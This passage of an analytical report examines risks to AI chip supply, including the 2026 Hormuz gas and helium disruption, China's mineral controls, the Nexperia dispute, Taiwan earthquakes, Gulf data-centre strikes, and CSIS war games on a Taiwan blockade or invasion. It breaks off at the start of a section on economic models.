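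Taiwan replaced the lost gas supplies, probably at a high price. By mid-March the authorities had secured gas until the middle of May and were negotiating with American suppliers for June. According to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a month later the government had enough gas until at least the end of May and was arranging more from other regions.

Chipmakers also worried about helium, which fabs use to cool wafers during etching, carry other gases and find leaks. Gas companies extract it from natural gas, so losing Qatar's gas plants meant losing their helium too. Qatar normally makes about a third of the world's supply and stopped production in March, according to CBS News' *It's not just oil*. Taiwan's chipmakers were more exposed than any other major buyer. Hsiao (2026) calculates in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*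 that they bought nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. Rare gases also include neon, krypton and xenon, so the share for helium alone may differ somewhat.

TSMC told investors in April that it bought helium from several suppliers in different regions and held a safety stock, but it did not say how many weeks the stock would last. Liquid helium slowly boils away, so no company can store it in that form indefinitely. Because TSMC is by far the largest chipmaker in Taiwan, its account is hard to reconcile with the 88 per cent figure unless its suppliers outside Qatar could quickly send more. They apparently could, since Yu (2026) reports in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* that Asian buyers were relying more on American helium by July.

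The South Korean memory makers gave similar assurances. SK Hynix said in April that it had diversified its suppliers of helium and bromine, which fabs use in etching, and had enough of both in stock, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix*. Samsung reported no material disruption and credited its inventories and alternative shipping, according to S&P Global (2026). Companies have reason to reassure investors during a crisis, so their later results are better evidence.

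### What happened to AI chip output

TSMC's sales grew faster in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and its sales of chips for high-performance computing (HPC), which include AI accelerators, grew faster still. Estimated HPC revenue in the table is total revenue multiplied by the HPC share.

| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC revenue | Change on previous quarter | HPC share | HPC revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
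| First | $35.9 billion | +6.4% | 61% | About $21.9 billion |
| Second | $40.2 billion | +12.0% | 66% | About $26.5 billion |
| Third | $46.7 billion | +16.2% | 68% | About $31.8 billion |

The third quarter is the most informative because the advanced wafers TSMC sold then entered its fabs when Gulf gas and helium were scarcest. These wafers take 14 to 20 weeks to make, so those sold between July and September were started roughly between mid-February and late June. Sales still beat the company's own forecast, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. TSMC expects sales to rise again in the fourth quarter, by about 14 per cent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

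Higher prices alone are unlikely to explain a 45 per cent rise in HPC revenue over two quarters. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) also shows that the company used more of its capacity in the second quarter than in the first. A fab that lacked power or helium would have used less of its capacity. Executives did not mention any shortage of energy or materials in their prepared remarks.

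The memory makers' revenue is weaker evidence. Sales at Samsung's chip division rose 56 per cent in the second quarter, according to Samsung (2026), but much of that increase must have come from the steep rise in memory prices. SK Hynix's production schedule is more useful, because a company rationing helium would be very unlikely to start making a new product and plan to expand its production. SK Hynix began mass production of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, in the same quarter and planned to expand it significantly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Can SK hynix Quell the 'AI Bubble' With Record Results?* (2026).

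AI chips were scarce throughout 2026, but there is no sign that the closure of the strait reduced their output. Samsung blamed strong demand and the time it takes to build new factories, according to Cyprus Mail's *Samsung reports record profit as chip income jumps 49 fold* (2026). TSMC gave much the same explanation. The closure may still have led to the loss of a few wafers that nobody has reported.

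It also did not noticeably raise the cost of making chips. TSMC warned in April that more expensive gases and chemicals might reduce its profits. Its gross margin then rose from 66.2 to 67.7 per cent before falling to 66.4 per cent in the third quarter, a drop TSMC attributed mainly to its new 2-nanometre process. This supports Akimitsu's view that higher input prices matter far less than being unable to get an input at all.

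Early in the war, a Bloomberg analyst predicted that a helium shortage would lead chipmakers to prioritise AI chips over less profitable products. TSMC's smartphone sales fell by 4 per cent in the second quarter while its high-performance computing sales rose by 20 per cent. But TSMC said expensive components and an uncertain economy had weakened consumer demand, and smartphone sales recovered in the third quarter. Chipmakers probably would favour AI chips in a real helium shortage, but the events of 2026 did not test this.

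### How Taiwan got its gas, and where the strait stands

Other exporters did not replace all the lost gas. The International Trade Centre found that they increased shipments of 10 of the 12 products it examined, but made up the full loss only for ammonia and one type of plastic. In April, some LNG importers must therefore have used up stocks, burned other fuels or consumed less. Taiwan avoided a shortage because it could find other sellers and pay them.

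Shipping through the strait has only partly recovered. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June after agreeing to extend a ceasefire, then declared the strait closed again on 20 June, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). Iran attacked more ships in July, although some LNG tankers kept crossing.

Qatar's helium production is probably still well below normal, because the helium comes from the same natural gas that Qatar exports as LNG. Qatar loaded 2.7 million tonnes of LNG in October, less than half of the 6.2 million tonnes it exported in February. October was still the best month for Gulf LNG exports since the war began. According to ship-tracking data in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, 31 loaded LNG tankers left the Gulf that month, up from 23 in September.

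Yet attacks on shipping were also more frequent in October and November than in any earlier month of the war, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026). In late November, the US Navy was helping about 32 ships a day cross the Strait of Hormuz, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). About 138 ships a day crossed in 2025, but that figure includes all traffic, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. On 1 December, ships were still crossing under American protection while Iran claimed that three more tankers had hit mines, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Reports More Tanker Blasts Near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

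### China's mineral controls

War in the Gulf interrupted supplies that exporters still wanted to sell, whereas China has withheld minerals to put pressure on the United States. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of HBM and more chipmaking equipment, China banned shipments of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite.

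China then extended its export controls to rare earths, a group of 17 metals used mainly in magnets, coatings and lasers. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, in response to President Trump's tariffs. In October it added five more and claimed authority over some foreign goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The October rules also required case-by-case approval for rare earths used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or to make the equipment that produces such chips.

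The table's shares of world gallium, antimony and graphite production are US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, as given in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

| Material | Use in chips or chipmaking | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power and radio chips, and lasers for optical links between servers | 99% of primary low-purity gallium |
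| Germanium | Mixed with silicon in parts of advanced transistors; also in optical fibre | Leading producer and exporter |
| Antimony | Changes how silicon conducts; flame retardant in circuit boards | 36% of mined antimony |
| Graphite | Heat-resistant parts of the furnaces that grow silicon crystals | About 80% of natural graphite |
| Superhard materials | Synthetic diamond for cutting and polishing wafers | Leading producer |
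| Rare earths | Magnets in motors that position wafers; yttrium coatings that protect etching chambers | Refines most of the world's supply |

An AI processor consists mostly of silicon and metal wiring and contains very little of these materials, so a long cut-off would probably hurt chipmaking first through the tools. A fab could keep using its lithography machines for years without new magnets, but it regularly replaces the coated parts of its etching chambers. A cut-off could also cause shortages of optical links and power components for servers, even if the supply of processors held up.

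Chipmakers do not publish how much gallium or germanium they hold, so nobody outside the companies knows how long their stocks would have lasted. China's ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony was a poor test of those stocks, because it applied only to shipments to the United States, and fabs in Taiwan and South Korea could still buy from China under licence. Traders also found ways around the ban. In early 2025, American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply, although neither country mines much of it. Prices of the banned metals rose steeply outside China, but AI chip production kept growing.

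The licences for rare earths caused more trouble, mainly for carmakers. Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it ran short of rare-earth magnets. Carmakers usually keep small stocks and use far more rare earths than chipmakers do. The October rules would have been a bigger threat to AI chips, since they covered foreign fabs directly. But China suspended them in November 2025, before most of them took effect, so it is unclear how strictly China would have applied them.

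China's rare-earth controls did little damage to chip production, but they did influence American policy. In May 2025 the US government told the main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China. It lifted that restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. Later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip was linked to the same deal on rare-earth magnets.

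After a second exchange of restrictions in the autumn, Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October, and both governments suspended measures for a year. China suspended its October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries. The talks also covered tariffs and other trade issues, so the minerals were not the only reason for the American concessions. But without China's mineral controls, Washington probably would not have given up a new export control within six weeks of issuing it. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times also concludes that China's controls helped push Washington to back down.

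China has extended both suspensions, but only for about two months. The October rare-earth rules stay suspended until 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce also expires. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony stays suspended until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exporters still need licences, and China still forbids sales to the American military. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that the extension is not "an elimination of China's export-control regime".

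Washington has continued to issue new controls despite the threat. The Commerce Department announced its remote-access rule in mid-November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and China extended the suspensions anyway. Either side could still end the arrangement in January. If China reimposed the October rules in full, chipmakers outside the United States would have to show how they planned to use Chinese rare earths, and Beijing could delay approval indefinitely.

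### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, mostly for cars. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. On 30 September 2025, a day after the United States extended the list to subsidiaries, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

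The ban was effective because Nexperia sent about 70 per cent of its output to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing. The company made many of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but Europe didn't have enough capacity to package and test them. Arizona's fab depends on Taiwanese packaging in much the same way.

Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico in late October and reduced output in the United States and Canada. Other manufacturers searched for substitutes, and brokers sharply raised their prices for the remaining parts. Other chipmakers made similar chips, but a carmaker usually has to test and approve a new part before using it, even one that costs a few cents.

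Diplomacy ended the immediate crisis. In early November, after the Trump–Xi meeting, China began to exempt chips for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the European and Chinese parts of the company remained in dispute, and the European side had already stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

The Nexperia dispute did not affect AI accelerators, but it showed that a shortage of cheap power components can stop production of far more valuable products. AI servers also contain many of these components. Nvidia and its suppliers could probably outbid carmakers for them, but might still have to wait while engineers approved replacements.

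### Earthquakes in Taiwan

On 3 April 2024 an earthquake interrupted production at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. The magnitude 7.2 quake, the island's strongest in 25 years, struck near Hualien on the east coast. TSMC evacuated some fabs, and its machines stopped automatically. More than 70 per cent were working again within 10 hours, and all were working by the end of the third day. The company had to scrap some unfinished wafers, but its buildings and EUV machines escaped serious damage and the power stayed on. TSMC estimated its losses after insurance at about NT$3 billion, less than half a per cent of its revenue in that quarter.

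The second earthquake, a magnitude 6.4 on 21 January 2025, was weaker but much closer to TSMC's large plants in Tainan. TSMC had most of its production running again within days, but it lost more wafers than in 2024. It did not publish a number, and press estimates ranged from about 10,000 to more than 30,000. TSMC could process roughly 17 million 12-inch wafers a year at the time, or about 46,000 a day, so even the highest estimate is less than one day's output. TSMC lost a larger share of its advanced chip output, because Tainan makes so many of those chips. The company slightly lowered its revenue expectations for the quarter but kept its forecast for the year. It lost about NT$5.3 billion after insurance.

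In both cases TSMC relied on its engineers being able to reach the fabs, suppliers being able to send parts and specialists, and the power grid working. A war might take away any of these. The earthquakes also mainly destroyed unfinished wafers, while a missile that hit a cleanroom would destroy the machines as well.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The war with Iran also damaged computing equipment that was already in use. On 1 March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware.

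AWS runs its cloud in regions, each with several separate groups of data centres, so customers can keep running if one group fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three groups in its UAE region at once. They damaged buildings and disrupted power, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Banks, payment services and delivery companies lost access to their systems, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported AWS's warning that recovery would take a long time.

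Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later in March. AWS did not confirm whether its buildings had been directly damaged that time, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions.

AWS has not published how many servers it lost or whether they included AI accelerators, but the damage was clearly too small to affect the world's supply of AI compute. The strikes show that a few drones can shut down large data centres for a long time without destroying the chips. Many customers were able to move to other regions because AWS had spare capacity there. A company that lost a very large training cluster would find it much harder to move, since few other sites have as many linked accelerators and their owners are already using them.

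### Why a blockade of Taiwan would be different

Chipmakers got through these shocks by drawing on stockpiles until they could buy from other suppliers. The Hormuz crisis is the most encouraging case, as it has lasted nine months without visibly reducing AI chip output. But Taiwan lost only some of its suppliers, and its ports stayed open. A complete blockade would cut off American gas and helium as well as Qatari supplies, whatever price Taiwan offered.

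Taiwan's LNG stock would then have to cover all of its gas use, and would last 11 days instead of about 30. The fabs might still have power after that, because Taiwan holds larger stocks of coal and oil and the government could cut off other users first. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity, so such rationing could keep its fabs running for some time. Blockade war games have examined more closely how long the grid might last.

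A blockade would also interrupt many inputs at once. In 2026, chipmakers could concentrate on finding gas, helium and a few chemicals while silicon wafers and photoresists kept arriving from Japan and HBM from South Korea. If a blockade stopped all of these supplies, production would last only until the first essential input ran out, however large the stocks of the others.

Stocks of materials in Taiwan would also not help customers abroad if finished chips could not leave. Accelerators are small and valuable enough to send by air, so a coast guard quarantine that restricted only ships might let exports continue while materials and fuel ran down. A military blockade would probably close the airspace too, and TSMC could then not deliver AI chips to customers abroad even if it gave them priority over phone chips.

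Hormuz also shows how long it can take to reopen a sea route. After nine months of war, traffic is still far below normal even with the US Navy protecting ships, and Qatar's LNG exports are still less than half their earlier level. Reopening routes to Taiwan could be harder, because China has a far stronger navy than Iran and Taiwan is much closer to Chinese ports and missile bases than to American ones.

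## What war games and military studies say about Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan's ports stayed open throughout the supply shocks of 2026. War games provide most of the evidence on what might happen to its chip plants if China closed those ports or attacked the island.

In a war game, teams play governments or armed forces and make decisions in turns, and the designers' rules determine what happens. The players are usually current and former officials, academics and other experts, according to *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (2022). Some designers also use detailed models to work out the result of each move. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* explains that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used analogies with past military operations and estimates of how often each weapon destroys its target to help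 decide battles in its invasion game.

A single game shows only one way events could unfold. When researchers repeat a game and change one assumption at a time, they learn which assumptions matter. In CSIS's blockade games, Taiwan ran out of natural gas after about ten days in almost every version, largely regardless of who joined the fighting. But Taiwan's electricity supply at the end of the games ranged from zero to normal, depending mainly on whether American forces intervened and whether Taiwan had protected its grid.

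These results are not probabilities, because the share of games that ended a certain way partly depends on which games CSIS chose to play and how often. It left out match-ups with an obvious winner and played the evenly matched ones several times. Every blockade game also assumed that China had decided on a blockade and that Taiwan would resist.

Few war games examine chip production. Becca Wasser, who helped design a chip-focused game for CNAS in 2022, said that most games about China concentrate on conventional military threats. In that game, TSMC's production was disrupted for two months, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. The team playing China bought stakes in TSMC and ASML to get preferential access to chips, and the American team failed to persuade Taiwan's team to share technology and build advanced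 fabs abroad. The two-month figure comes from a role-playing exercise, so it is weak evidence of how long a real disruption would last.

Players may also know too little about chips to make realistic decisions about them. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise with American officials and representatives of industries that rely on semiconductors. Most participants did not know how interdependent the supply chain was, or how long it would take to build an alternative to Taiwan.

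### The main studies

CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Researchers played the game 24 times, and most games covered three to four weeks. The results ranged from a quick Chinese defeat through stalemate to a Chinese victory, according to Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023). In most games, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and the war devastated Taiwan's economy. Chip production would therefore probably collapse even if China lost. The games ended too early to show how production might recover, since an advanced wafer takes months to process.

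*How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a 2024 CSIS study, sets out two scenarios for a much milder form of pressure. It is based on research, tabletop exercises and surveys of experts rather than a series of repeated games. China would announce stricter customs rules and send its coast guard to board ships that did not comply, for example near the port of Kaohsiung, Taiwan News reported. Only 13 per cent of the American experts and 9 per cent of the Taiwanese experts surveyed were completely confident that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine.

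The most useful study for chips is *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), which reports on 26 CSIS war games about a blockade of Taiwan in 2028. In 21 games, CSIS staff played both sides for 20 simulated weeks and kept to a fixed level of violence. In the other five, 50 outside experts could choose to escalate or negotiate over three to five simulated weeks. None of the players came from China.

China's options in these games escalated from boarding ships, as in a quarantine, to using submarines and mines, then openly attacking ships at sea, and finally striking Taiwan itself and American and Japanese bases. For each week, the researchers estimated how many cargo ships were available, how many got through, and how those deliveries affected Taiwan's economy. They modelled electricity and chip production, so readers can trace how each type of attack would affect the fabs.

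The Washington think tank FDD (2025) ran another exercise, "Energy Siege", with a Taiwanese research centre. The team playing China delayed Taiwan's fuel imports over several months through red tape, cyber-attacks and disinformation. Fox News reported that a long disruption to liquefied natural gas supplies could cripple Taiwan's grid within weeks and disrupt the global chip supply. *The Taiwan scenarios 1*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, likewise argues that if President Xi wanted to speed up unification, he would probably prefer a quarantine or subversion to open war. The exercises suggest that China could threaten the fabs without firing a shot, but they do not establish that this pressure would work.

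### Shipping and electricity

A blockade would begin to work before China sank or seized many ships. All the shipping experts Cancian consulted said that commercial lines would obey Chinese notices to stay away. Nearly all shipping charters contain a clause that ends insurance in the affected area if any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council fight each other. A Chinese quarantine would not trigger this clause as long as the United States stayed out, but an American attempt to break the quarantine by force probably would.

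Taiwan would then need its own ships, government insurance and crews willing to take the risk. In most of the games, foreign ships unloaded in Japan, and ships under Taiwanese or American control carried the cargo the rest of the way. There were too few LNG tankers for this, since Taiwan had only two of its own in the standard version of the game and could buy at most one more per week.

CSIS calculated what would happen if nothing reached Taiwan. Natural gas would run out by the third week, cutting electricity production to 73 per cent of normal. CSIS assumed that chipmakers would get priority for electricity, so they would keep operating while other factories lost half their output. Coal would run out in week nine, cutting electricity production to 24 per cent of normal and stopping almost all manufacturing, including chipmaking.

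Two more weeks of fuel in stock and a rationing plan would delay the loss of chip production, which would fall by half in week 12 and stop around week 18. But if Taiwan replaced nuclear and coal power with more gas and renewables, as it has planned, production would halve in week three and stop in week seven. Taiwan has already moved some way towards this riskier mix. In May 2025 it shut down its last nuclear power plant, which provided about 6 per cent of its electricity capacity. CSIS assumed that the plant was still running.

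The table shows how electricity production changed in some of the other games. The last column is inferred from CSIS's rationing rules, under which chip and electronics plants lose 44 per cent of their power when the island's total supply falls to 40 per cent of normal, and 92 per cent when it falls to 20 per cent.

| China's action | Response | Electricity production | Likely effect on chip production |
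|---|---|---|---|
| Boards ships | Taiwan stays in its own waters | Below 50% of normal from week 9 | Large cuts from about week 9 |
| Boards ships | Taiwan's navy and air force fight back | Lowest point 61%; normal by week 14 | Little or none |
| Uses submarines and mines | Taiwan fights alone | About one third by week 10 | Cut by more than half |
| Uses submarines and mines | US forces help near Taiwan | Normal from week 7 | Little or none |
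| Attacks ships openly | US forces help near Taiwan | Normal by week 13 | Small or temporary |
| Also bombs Taiwan's grid | US forces help near Taiwan | Zero in week 5, then below 10% | Complete halt |

The outcome therefore depends more on who resists than on whether China announces a quarantine or a blockade. Chip production would survive some military blockades if American convoys got through, but it could fail under a coast guard quarantine if Taiwan did not fight back. The convoy results also depend on technical assumptions. When CSIS gave China better anti-ship missiles, Taiwan's electricity production fell to about 60 per cent in week seven and stayed near that level, even with American help.

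Taiwan might not give chipmakers the priority that CSIS assumed. In May 2026, the state power company Taipower said it treated all industrial users equally, including chipmakers, Taipei Times reported. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the government could still protect the chip industry at the expense of others. FDD's *Power Under Pressure* (2025) says Taiwan would have to choose between electricity for hospitals, schools and homes and electricity for industry. Taipower's statement describes peacetime policy, and a government that needed foreign help would have good reason to keep its most important export going. But voters might not accept putting chipmakers first for many weeks, especially if China prevented the chips from leaving.

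Priority also helps only if the grid is stable, because a sudden power failure can spoil wafers in many of a fab's machines at once. In 2017, workers accidentally cut off the gas supply to a single generating site and blacked out parts of the island (Insurance Journal, 2017). TSMC apparently escaped damage, but a grid that had lost its gas and then its coal would be much more likely to fail suddenly.

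### Materials, parts and engineers

CSIS assumed that a lack of materials would not stop the fabs, because their most important inputs are not heavy or bulky. This would hold only if aircraft could still carry finished chips out and dangerous chemicals and gases in, either on civilian flights with special permission or on military planes. CSIS assumed that other industries would run out of materials after one week.

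This is probably the study's weakest assumption for judging what would happen to the fabs. Photoresists and spare parts are easy to fly in, but fabs also use large volumes of acids and solvents, and suppliers normally ship helium in heavy insulated containers. Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics told the Taipei Times that China could block chipmaking inputs and exports as well as energy. Some of the inputs come from China, which provides 37 per cent of Taiwan's non-energy imports if trade across the strait is counted as a whole.

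Chipmakers do not publish how many weeks of each material they hold, but it is reasonable to infer that a complete sea and air blockade would stop some production lines within a few weeks to two months. If so, chipmakers could run out of materials before Taiwan runs out of coal for generating electricity. Under a quarantine that left the airspace open, a shortage of electricity would more likely limit production.

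Losing spare parts and outside engineers would reduce output more slowly. ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron service their machines regularly, and foreign governments would probably advise their citizens to leave Taiwan early in a crisis. Taiwanese staff could do much of the routine work and take parts from idle machines. Output would then fall over months as machines broke down, if nothing else went wrong, though no published war game models this.

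A military blockade that closed the airspace would stop chip exports long before it stopped production. Escorted ships that brought fuel to Taiwan could carry chips on the way back, since a year's output of accelerators would fit on very few of them. CSIS did not examine this possibility, and the trip out could be as dangerous as the trip in. In one game, Taiwan sent seven LNG tankers through the blockade at once, and China seized five on the way in and the other two as they left Taiwanese waters.

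### Strikes and invasion

China could stop the fabs without hitting them, by cutting off their electricity. In the game where China bombed the grid and American forces could fight only near Taiwan, convoys had restored imports to normal by week 11, but Taiwan had almost no electricity. CSIS repeated the game assuming that each strike did half as much damage to the grid and that Taiwan repaired it twice as fast. Electricity production never fell below 47 per cent and was back to normal by week 20. Strengthening the grid and preparing to repair it faster would probably do more to keep the fabs running than stockpiling more fuel, though CSIS may have overestimated the benefits.

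American attacks on Chinese bases did not fully restore Taiwan's power either. Even when the United States fought without geographical limits and both countries had prepared well, the unprotected grid had recovered to only 78 per cent by week 20. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* adds that in the most likely blockade scenarios, China would also bombard Taiwan's stockpiles, so they might not last as long as their size suggests.

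An invasion would probably stop chip production within days. The 2023 invasion game began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force in the first hours, according to DIGITIMES. TSMC would presumably send its workers home and shut down its machines, as it does in a strong earthquake. Most of its fabs are in cities along Taiwan's west coast, which faces China, so fighting could damage them even if neither side targeted them.

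The best evidence on restarting chip plants comes from peacetime disruptions. In February 2021, a winter storm forced Samsung to shut its plant in Austin, Texas. The utility had warned the company and the building was intact, but production did not return to normal until the end of March. TSMC recovered from earthquakes much faster because power and supplies remained available. After a long blockade, engineers would have to clean and test thousands of machines, possibly while parts were scarce.

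Together, the games and these accidents support the following rough estimates. Figures marked with an asterisk are inferences that no game has tested.

| Action | How soon fabs would stop | How soon they could restart |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine that lets most cargo through | They might slow down but not stop* | Little to restart* |
| Quarantine that stops nearly all ships | About week 9 | One to three months after fuel returns* |
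| Military blockade by sea and air | Between a few weeks* and week 9 | One to three months after supplies return* |
| Strikes on the grid only | At once to week 5 | Several months, mostly spent on repairing the grid* |
| Invasion, or strikes on the fabs | Within days* | Months if the damage is light*; years if cleanrooms and EUV machines are lost |

Buyers would wait longer than these restart times for accelerators, because a new wafer takes another five to seven months to become a finished product.

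### Could China run TSMC's fabs?

Most analysts who have studied the question think China would get little from the fabs if it captured them after a war. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argues that China could not resume production because the United States and its allies control vital inputs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in a 2022 television interview that an invasion would leave the fabs unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, parts, software and help with faults.

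China would also have trouble staffing the plants, because some of TSMC's engineers would flee and could not easily be replaced. China cannot import EUV machines, so few engineers there have run one in production. China could force or pay Taiwanese engineers to work, but they would still lack ASML's spare parts and support.

Captured fabs might still be of some use to China. It already makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and its own suppliers can service some of the simpler machines. With enough time and undamaged equipment, it could probably restart some older production lines in Taiwan. Chinese engineers could also study the EUV machines and TSMC's process records, which might help China's domestic industry years later. These gains would add little to the supply of AI chips in the short term, because current accelerators are made on TSMC's EUV lines.

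China might gain from capturing the fabs even if they never ran again. American companies buy most of TSMC's AI chips, while export controls keep the best of them from Chinese companies, so the United States would lose far more AI compute than China if the fabs stopped permanently. China would lose too, because its manufacturers need many other Taiwanese chips, so it is unclear whether Beijing would want the fabs to stop.

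China might be able to gain control of TSMC without invading Taiwan. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which a Chinese military exercise cuts off Taiwan until food and fuel run short and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. China's state chip fund and SMIC then offer to buy 51 per cent of TSMC, and Beijing promises to protect air and sea traffic if Taipei accepts.

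A forced sale would leave the plants intact and most of the staff in place, which would weaken the usual reasons for thinking China could not run them. Washington and its allies could still refuse to supply a Chinese-owned TSMC, but they would then lose access to its chips, which no other company could replace at the time. They might instead keep supplying the plants in return for a share of the output. This would preserve much of the world's AI compute but give Beijing a say in who received it.

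### Disabling or destroying the plants

The United States and its partners might try to stop China from using the fabs. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable chipmaking machines if China invaded. People familiar with the matter said that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely shut down its machines in Taiwan, and that the remote shutoff applied to EUV machines. Both companies declined to comment, so outsiders do not know whether the shutoff would work if communications failed, or whether Chinese engineers could undo it.

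Remote disabling has an advantage over destroying the plants because it may be reversible. If Taiwan survived the war, ASML could presumably help restart the machines it had locked. The machines also need frequent maintenance and would eventually stop without spare parts, so a remote shutdown would mainly make them stop sooner.

Two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, argued in "Broken Nest", a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal, that the United States could no longer be sure of defeating an invasion, so it should make Taiwan less attractive to conquer. Under their proposal, Taiwan and the United States would announce in advance that an invasion would lead to the destruction of TSMC's plants, on which China's industry also relied. To make the threat believable, they suggested an automatic mechanism for destroying the plants, so that Taiwan's leaders would not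 have to decide during a war. They also wanted plans to bring Taiwanese chip engineers to safety.

The proposal would work only if losing Taiwanese chips hurt China enough to change its decision. Critics reply that Beijing wants Taiwan for political and historical reasons, and that a leader willing to risk war with the United States would probably accept losing some factories too. For AI, the threat has also weakened since 2021, because under the export controls the loss of the fabs would mostly hurt American AI companies.

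Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that there was no need to destroy TSMC, because it could not produce advanced chips without foreign equipment and parts. In May 2023, the American congressman Seth Moulton said that threatening to blow up TSMC was one of the ideas under discussion in Washington. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, replied that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying Taiwanese facilities.

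Their objection is understandable. Taiwan would lose its most important industry, and the plan assumes that it has already lost the war, which could discourage its people from fighting. The plan could also weaken foreign support, since other countries care about Taiwan's fate partly because of the fabs. Chen's argument is the most damaging to the proposal. If China could not run captured fabs, threatening to destroy them would add little to deterrence, and someone might carry out the plan by mistake or too early.

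### A wider war

In two of the five CSIS games where players could escalate freely, American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan, where they were aimed at air bases. Cancian estimated economic effects only for Taiwan, and South Korea did not have its own team. The games show that the fighting could spread to Japan, but they provide almost no direct evidence about Japanese fabs or South Korean memory plants.

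China would have reasons not to attack Japanese chip plants. In the CSIS games, it needed its long-range missiles for air bases and ships, and in the widest war it ran out of them. Attacking factories would also have given Japan more reason to fight. But China could still attack the plants in a long war, especially once Taiwan's fabs had stopped and Japan's had become more valuable to the United States. TSMC's Japanese site is on Kyushu, which American and Japanese forces reinforced in one of the games.

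Fighting could cut Japanese suppliers off from their customers without damaging their factories. When fighting made Japanese waters unsafe in its war games, CSIS moved the transfer point for Taiwan-bound cargo from Japan to Australia. Ships carrying wafers and photoresists from Japan would face the same danger, although companies could fly the lighter goods out of airports farther from the fighting. Losing these supplies would mainly hurt fabs outside Taiwan that were still working, including those in Arizona.

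South Korea could be drawn into the conflict because it hosts American forces, or because North Korea used the opportunity to attack. The country imports nearly all its energy, mostly by sea, and insurers could stop covering ships in nearby waters even if Seoul stayed neutral. A long halt in South Korean HBM production would limit the supply of AI chips almost everywhere. Only Micron could offer a sizeable alternative, and it too makes much of its memory in East Asia.

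Data centres in the continental United States are much farther from the fighting, and none of the attacks that CSIS reports from its free-play games reached the US mainland. CSIS excluded nuclear war from all its games. Cyber-attacks are a more plausible danger. American agencies warned in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks to prepare to disrupt them in a crisis. An attack on the power supply could shut down a data centre for hours or days, but its chips would usually survive. American-owned data centres in Japan and elsewhere in East Asia would be more exposed to physical attack, as Amazon's were in the Gulf.

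## Economic models of a Taiwan crisis

War games help to show how Taiwan's chip production might stop, and economists have estimated the effects elsewhere. Their best-known estimate is that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion in the first year. Most of that would be lost output of phones, cars, machinery and their components, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI compute would be lost. But a slump that large could also cut off funding for AI chips.

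### How the loss of one input spreads

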